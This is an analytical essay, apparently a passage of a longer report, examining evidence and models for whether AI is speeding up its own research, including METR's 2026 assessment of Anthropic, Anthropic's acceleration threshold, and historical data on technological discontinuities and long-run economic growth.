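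One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power looked like good substitutes.

The answer reversed when one assumption changed. In the second version, progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ became −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

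The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. A later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments, which suggests a very different split. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

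Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run many more tests on the chips they already have. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers might choose better experiments, catch mistakes before running each one and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

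These replies work only if small experiments are informative enough. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better software also makes the largest models more powerful, so the number of experiments a company can run at that scale stays the same. A company that learns from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many, but it gets that gain only once. To keep getting past the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones.

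Some software improvements may also work only on large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used for training and A is the level of software. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further then has no effect unless T also rises. They cite evidence from Gundlach and others that past progress did depend on scale in this way, though less starkly. If so, researchers would make slower software progress without a chip boom than they have made during one.

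Training a new system can also take months, which would seem to set a minimum length for each round of improvement. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a larger system. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

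Research also gets harder to divide as more people or machines work on it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* presents this as the main obstacle. Suppose that research output grows only with the square root of labour, and that r, measured from past growth rates, is still 1.2. Progress would still accelerate, but each doubling would take 0.94 times as long as the last instead of 0.89. If the first doubling took a month, the doubling times would add up to about 18 months instead of nine.

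### Tasks that stay with people

The equations also assume that AI does all the research. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad uses this limit to argue that a single bottleneck could slow self-improvement. For example, if a company's AI wrote and tested code instantly but its staff had to decide which results to trust, the company would still have to wait for them.

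That limit rises if AI gradually takes over the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating efficiency, which lets a given amount of computing power do more research, from capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In a simple version, people start with a tenth of the work, and their share halves each time technology improves fourfold. After a thousandfold improvement, their share is about 0.3%, which raises the limit from 10 times the original speed to about 320 times. If AI became more efficient without learning to do any new tasks, the limit would stay at 10 times.

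Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough. Their model also lets computing power grow, since richer companies and economies can pay for more research. In one simulation, they automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of automation.

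If AI is good at only some parts of the work, the likely result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the cost of that process to nothing, the total cost only halves. Progress could accelerate while that process improves, then stall because the other doesn't. Tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, are the most likely to improve quickly. Some of these tasks leave little room for improvement, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

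### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (research gained from better AI) × (capability gained from better software) > 1

They set r at 1 because AI software efficiency and the research effort behind it both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so a gain of 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

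The actual gain is estimated at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points multiplied productivity by four, each point raised it by 9%. Doubling software would then raise research effort by 48%, and the next doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

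According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very probably too high. Staff productivity is also only one part of research effort, since experiments need chips too. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only 4%. But the threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate listed in the paper has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which is less than the 9% calculated in the paper. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than the paper assumes, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

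The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that the first eight points made no difference and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain. Each of those later points would then have contributed a 19% gain, above the threshold. If the total gain had been twofold, each would have contributed 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was probably getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

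If that point comes, AI systems could rapidly become better at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at work whose results are harder to check. The authors consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all of AI's abilities. To measure the loop properly, they would need to know how much AI companies spend running their own models for research, but they found no public data on this.

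## Has AI already begun to speed up its own development, and how was that measured?

Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate the strength of the feedback without access to internal records, but in August 2026 Anthropic let staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, examine its records. The staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until 29 October, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

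### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In return for access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress.

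Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other companies go faster too. Even if he is right, readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR's staff disagreed about the evidence they saw, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

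The main measurement that Anthropic allowed METR to publish uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before that, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

### Estimating a change of slope

The usual way to measure such a change is to fit two straight lines that meet at a bend. If the bend is at time T, then

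score before the bend = c + vt

score after the bend = c + vt + d(t − T)

where c is the starting level, v is the original rate of progress and d is the extra rate after the bend. The acceleration is (v + d)/v. A computer chooses c, v and d so that the lines pass as close as possible to the models' actual scores.

METR's later line rises by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. An acceleration of 1.9 means the earlier line rose by about 15 points a year. An error near the bend affects both slopes. If Anthropic's best model in October 2025 were really three points better than its score, the earlier line would have risen by 17 points a year and the later one by only 26, for an acceleration of about 1.5.

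The confidence interval covers random scatter around the lines, but not uncertainty about how to draw them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost no speedup to explain, to 2.9.

The estimated acceleration depends as much on the baseline as on recent progress. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. If the normal pace were 20 points a year, the same 29 points would represent an acceleration of 1.45. METR listed this among the reasons its estimate might be too high. When it included models from all developers, it got an acceleration of only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its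 models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

METR's figure was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanied that model, because METR added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed three of them, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Including them makes sense because the question is how fast the company is progressing, not how fast it releases products. But dating older models by release and newer ones by the end of training would make recent progress look too fast, since a company may finish training a model months before releasing it.

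The newer models make it difficult to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, which was possible to argue with only the public models. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the points well. This reading depends partly on a guess that Model 4 belongs to the larger Mythos class. If it does, part of the 1.9 figure comes from moving to a larger class of model, which a company can't do every year.

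Finally, AECI consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. AI also helps researchers most on such tasks, because it can try many solutions and keep the ones that pass. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace on these tasks while improving more slowly at managing a project or choosing a research question. METR also saw a possible error in the other direction, since AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

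### What caused the acceleration

METR could detect an acceleration from a series of scores, but to attribute it to AI, it also needed to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody observed. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. That removes one important rival explanation but leaves others, such as better training methods or a larger staff.

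The share of the acceleration attributed to AI also changed over time. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If so, those causes faded as AI's contribution grew to replace them, and the pace stayed high throughout. That may have happened, but a graph of test scores would look the same if the original causes had never faded. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that they did.

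The best rival explanation that outsiders can check, from a blogger known as nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's acceleration may simply have come from the same improvement in training that sped up OpenAI a year earlier. Epoch's public index accelerated in 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger pointed out that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because the assistants weren't good enough then.

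Epoch AI has evidence that reasoning training can speed up progress. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. So a new training method can produce a lasting change of slope without AI helping with the research. However, nostalgebraist's account has to explain the delay, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. On that account, the important step must have been a later and larger use of the method. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning, the kind of training involved, and still favoured AI as the main cause of the current pace. Outsiders can't tell how strongly those data supported METR's view.

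### Evidence from staff, code and automated tasks

If AI has sped up development at Anthropic, it should have made the company's researchers much more productive. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run.

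A randomised experiment would be better. In August 2025 METR began one with 57 software developers, who described each task before learning whether they could use AI on it. METR then compared how long tasks took when AI was allowed and when it wasn't. By February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the spread of AI had made productivity harder to measure this way. One likely difficulty is that developers who depend on AI will leave out tasks they would hate to do without it. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the experiment would underestimate how much time it saves overall.

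Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The gain would be much smaller than eightfold because research also depends on things other than code. If it depends equally on code and on everything else, and only the code increases, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, useful code rises only fourfold and output doubles. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

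Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, with people supervising. Anthropic put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, and every task had previously taken the same time, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A doubling would have to come mostly from AI helping people with the remaining work. Consistent with this, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and seldom through fully autonomous contributions.

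The index is a poor guide to when full automation might arrive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. A straight line through only the February and August figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while an exponential curve through them reaches it in November 2026. METR's finding that people still led most of the work in October makes the November date very unlikely. The 2028 date assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the early ones.

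### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting that threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to computing power or other inputs.

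METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. METR also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate at some time before AI contributed much, the relevant ratio would be lower than 1.9. But Anthropic doesn't need proof, only an expectation of doubled progress and a plausible link to AI.

Anthropic's public statements moved towards the threshold during 2026.

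| Date | Statement or finding |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the speed-up below a factor of 2 |
| September | The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic tells prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed it |

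The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. The public statement that progress had not doubled was compatible with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to 2.

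In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR had raised a related objection in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. That report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More importantly, METR thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. In an updated review that took account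 of Anthropic's planned corrections, METR found no remaining problem with how the company presented its evidence.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. She thinks the published findings show that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. McCandlish was more cautious, saying that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

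### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than two, perhaps by ten. Each step of her argument depends on an assumption.

Cotra starts by treating capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each used to provide half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, software must grow three times as fast to double the total growth rate, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If software used to provide two-thirds, it must grow 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

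Her next assumption is that software research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, with

research = √(labour × computing power)

If AI adds only labour, labour must rise by the square of the increase in research speed, so research two to three times as fast needs four to nine times the labour. In the terms of the previous section, this formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 2, the same gains would need only 3.3 to 6.1 times the labour. An elasticity of 0.5 would cap research at twice its old speed. If AI labour really did make software progress 2.5 times as fast at Anthropic, bottlenecks there are not yet that severe.

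AI might also have helped in ways the formula leaves out. For example, if it made each experiment use a third less computing power, Anthropic could run 1.5 times as many experiments on the same chips. Making research 2.5 times as fast would then take about 4.2 times the labour instead of 6.3.

Cotra's estimate is also uncertain because METR is uncertain about the acceleration itself. The table is based on the assumptions that software previously provided half of all growth and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

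| Overall acceleration | Required increase in software growth | Required increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3.0 | 5 times | 25 times |

The last step is to account for ideas getting harder to find as faster progress uses up the easy ones. Suppose software efficiency used to triple each year, AI has doubled that growth rate for six months, and r, the returns to research, is 1. Software is then √3, or 1.7, times as efficient as it would have been without AI, and further progress is harder by the same factor. Keeping up the doubled rate now takes 2 × 1.7 = 3.5 times as much research, and therefore 12 times the labour. If r is 2, it takes only about seven times the labour. If r is 1 but AI has doubled the growth rate for a full year, it takes 36 times the labour.

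Cotra's figure of ten is a reasonable middle value, but the calculation is too imprecise to rule out five or twenty. She notes that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported in the Slack polls. That agreement isn't strong confirmation, because METR gave those polls little weight and slightly different assumptions would have produced a very different number.

 

### Would superintelligence follow within a year?

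Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. The extrapolation depends on that condition, and a single change of slope shows only that progress is faster than before, not that it is still speeding up. The table uses 15 AECI points a year as the old pace and twice that as Anthropic's current pace.

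| Pace over the next year | Progress in the year, measured in years at the old pace | AECI points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 2 | 30 |
| Doubles every six months | 4.3 | 65 |
| Doubles every three months | 10.8 | 162 |

A 30-point gain is large, since only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch's similar scale. But Anthropic's models improved by about that much in the past year, and this did not produce superintelligence. Cotra's conclusion requires a result closer to those in the lower rows of the table.

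The evidence that AI progress is compounding is limited. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's public scores since late 2025 as roughly a straight line, though the data are sparse. METR reported signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its latest view.

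Cotra's own argument implies that compounding would be hard. In the example above with r at 1, the labour that AI adds must triple every six months just to keep software progress at twice its old rate. The figures in the Slack polls doubled in "a few months". If that means three or four months, they grew at a rate of roughly three- to fourfold every six months, which would keep the pace steady or raise it a little. If r is 2, labour needs to grow by only 1.7 times in six months, and the same rise would clearly accelerate progress. The forecast therefore depends on r, which researchers have not been able to estimate precisely.

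Sceptics can also point to the steady rise of Epoch's public index since September 2024. Ramez Naam, who had disputed the size of Mythos Preview's jump, asked in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Neither observation rules out that Anthropic has sped up. A company that starts behind can double its pace without raising the industry's best score until it takes the lead, and the public index leaves out unreleased models. But if AI assistance is the cause, other companies with similar tools should speed up too, and the index's steady rise is some evidence that they had not by September 2026.

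Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in a report on a workshop about automated AI research that new data may not settle disputes of this kind. The next few AECI scores could illustrate the problem. After six months, a constant pace would add 15 points and a pace that doubles every six months would add 22. That seven-point gap is slightly smaller than the one-off jump that observers attributed to Mythos Preview, so one unusual model could hide the gap or produce it without any doubling. After a year the gap would be 35 points, too large to miss, but by then Anthropic would already have made progress that would have taken more than four years at its old pace.

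## What do past technological and economic shifts show?

AI companies have only a few years of comparable scores, too few to show how often progress jumps suddenly or how long rapid growth lasts. Researchers have therefore looked at older records, from the heights of pyramids to the output of the world economy since prehistory. These records cover far more time, but researchers had to choose which cases to include, and many of the oldest figures are guesses.

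### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counts sudden leaps in older technologies. The research group looked for candidates by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt change (AI Impacts, 2019). It completed 21 case studies, covering 38 trends, from about 90 suggestions.

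A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured trend, sized by the years of earlier progress it equals:

size in years = (new value − previous value) / (past progress per year) − (years since the previous value)

Suppose the best machine of its kind produced 600 units five years ago, and that figure had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that produces 800 units represents 100 years of progress at that rate, achieved in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

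AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out, which was a matter of judgement. Of 39 large jumps, only 14 were also robust. Ten events caused those 14, because some events caused jumps on several measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and a ceramic superconductor from 1987.

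### Nuclear weapons and explosive power per kilogram

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it would take to match one kilogram of it. Early gunpowder, from around the year 800, rates about 0.5, and the strongest explosive of 1942 rates 1.85. Fat Man, the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, rates about 4,500, even when the weight of the whole bomb is counted.

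past growth = ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142 years ≈ 0.00115 a year

jump = ln(4,500 / 1.85) / 0.00115 ≈ 6,800 years

The three years between 1942 and 1945 make no difference to the rounded figure, but the choice of curve and data points does. A straight line through the same two early points gives 3.8 million years instead of 6,800, while an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder gives more than 3,000. The jump is enormous in every version, so it clearly happened, but the exact number of years means little.

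Explosive power per dollar did not clearly jump with the atomic bomb. In 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while making one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs. The comparison understates the cost of conventional bombing because it leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it does not show a sudden fall in the cost of explosive power. An air force could suddenly destroy a city with one aeroplane, but at a high cost.

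AI Impacts thinks the jump in explosive power with nuclear weapons more likely came from the energy of nuclear reactions than from the critical mass of material that a chain reaction needs. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so even a crude bomb was far stronger than anything before it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that people seem to have discovered that such weapons were possible only after they were already worth building, so there was no long period of weak early versions. A forecast that AI will jump in the same way needs a comparable reason, such as an undiscovered method that would be much stronger than present ones from its first use.

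### Gradual progress that shows up all at once

Steady improvement lay behind some of the ten jumps, as it did in the 50-step task. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. But it couldn't fly 1,600 miles, so it had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster and flying further. In 1919 one crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the record as a single jump.

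Grace points out that an observer could have forecast the similar jump in 1957, when intercontinental missiles arrived. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel very fast to cross an ocean, so anyone tracking the range of rockets could have predicted that the speed record would jump once rockets could fly that far. This is encouraging for people who track AI, provided they measure the underlying abilities as well as the headline result.

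The measures with the most discontinuities were not the most important ones. Counting small and doubtful discontinuities, the 16 trends that described a feature of a product, such as its height or size, averaged 4.6 each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun of 1918 could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, far above the earlier record, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Similarly, a sudden improvement on one AI test may not reflect an important change.

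### What base rate follows

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts describes this as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because it looked for trends with jumps. This selection could greatly inflate the rate. For example, if 50 of 1,000 trends contained a jump, and people suggested 16 of those 50 but only 34 of the 950 smooth ones, 32% of the suggested trends would contain a jump, compared with 5% of all 1,000.

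The 32% also covers a trend's whole recorded history, which may run to centuries. Trends averaged about 0.001 large robust jumps per year, or about a 1% chance in a decade. Applying the 32% to AI in the next ten years would overstate the chance about thirty times, even before correcting for how the cases were chosen.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere made a separate list of 50 technologies and estimated that between 8% and 24% of them had a big discontinuity. In a reply, AI Impacts compared the eight items that both projects had examined. It had found jumps in three, which suggests a rate of about 40%. But it noted that these were promising categories, some as broad as robotics, and that a broad category contains many technologies that never jump. The rate for a single technology should therefore be much lower.

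AI is among the cases without a large jump. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered a very short period. By the same measure, Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months, a jump of four months.

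That measure makes jumps look small in a field that is already advancing quickly. At 15 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 150 points, roughly seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. AI could change radically without a discontinuity large enough for AI Impacts to count.

A jump may be more useful as a warning of faster growth. Progress changed speed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that still needs checking. Rapid progress can also stop. After Egyptian pyramid builders raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5, nobody built anything taller for nearly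 4,000 years.

Whether something counts as a jump can depend on the growth trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the growth of the Royal Navy's ships had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

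### Has the world economy been accelerating all along?

Economists similarly disagree about whether the world economy has grown in steps or along a hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) divides two million years of world output into steps, called growth modes. In each mode, the economy doubles at a steady rate until a faster mode takes over. An earlier draft (Hanson 1998, revised May 2000) gives these estimates.

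| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The 6.3 years is the doubling time that industry would reach on its own. The actual economy was doubling about every 15 years, and in Hanson's model it was still partway through a long, gradual change from farming to industry.

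Each growth mode was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next were faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to two weeks. This narrow range is less certain than it looks because it comes from only three past speed-ups, one of which compares early humans with the growth of animal brains. A second model in the same draft, a simple sum of exponentials, fits almost as well and puts the next doubling time anywhere between 18 days and four years.

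Hanson's attempt to date the next growth mode did worse. His preferred model implied that a successor to industry would arrive in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the successor within a century or so, with the economy then doubling at least once a month.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a smooth acceleration instead:

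growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

This is the same equation as the one for fully automated research, with output in place of software, s as the constant and B in place of 1 − b. Output therefore accelerates towards infinity if B is above zero. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated that B was 0.55, so each doubling should take 2^(−0.55), or 0.68, times as long as the last.

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Under this equation, the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that about nine, and all the remaining doublings would be over by about 2060. Roodman's full model adds random shocks and gives a median date of 2047. That date is probably earlier because recent growth has been slower than the long record would predict.

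Roodman takes his model's projection of infinite output as a hint that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, though he doesn't believe the projection will come true. The economy might grow much faster, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. The model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 10⁻⁶⁹, but that figure assumes its equation will continue to hold, and historical data can't justify that much confidence in any equation.

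The theory behind the curve describes a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last link is now much weaker. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, although the country became far richer. AI could restore the link if companies can use higher output to build more AI systems that do research, as higher food output once supported more people. But a forecast of explosive growth would then depend on what AI can do, which data about ancient farming societies can't show.

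### How good are the ancient data?

Telling whether growth followed a smooth curve or a few steps requires good estimates for the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for the source of the population figures used in a classic 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

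Other datasets add little independent evidence because they draw on the same sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison's estimates for the years before 1500 rely heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they had not pulled their figures out of the sky, then added "Well, not often." Early output figures are no firmer, since the economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson adapted, calculated his from population.

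The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favours the view that growth accelerated continuously, showed in a reply to Garfinkel how much the evidence for acceleration can depend on a guess about the population in the year 1. Suppose the population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, which is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold, which is much more plausible and requires no acceleration.

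Garfinkel fitted Kremer's kind of equation to population data up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean steady growth, but he didn't trust the data enough to conclude much from this. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a one-off transition explains that at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

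In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that it was too narrow to test whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, as Kremer had found. He argued that if the growth rate rises with any positive power of output, the model still reaches infinite output in finite time. But he conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all over. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that reached in 1820.

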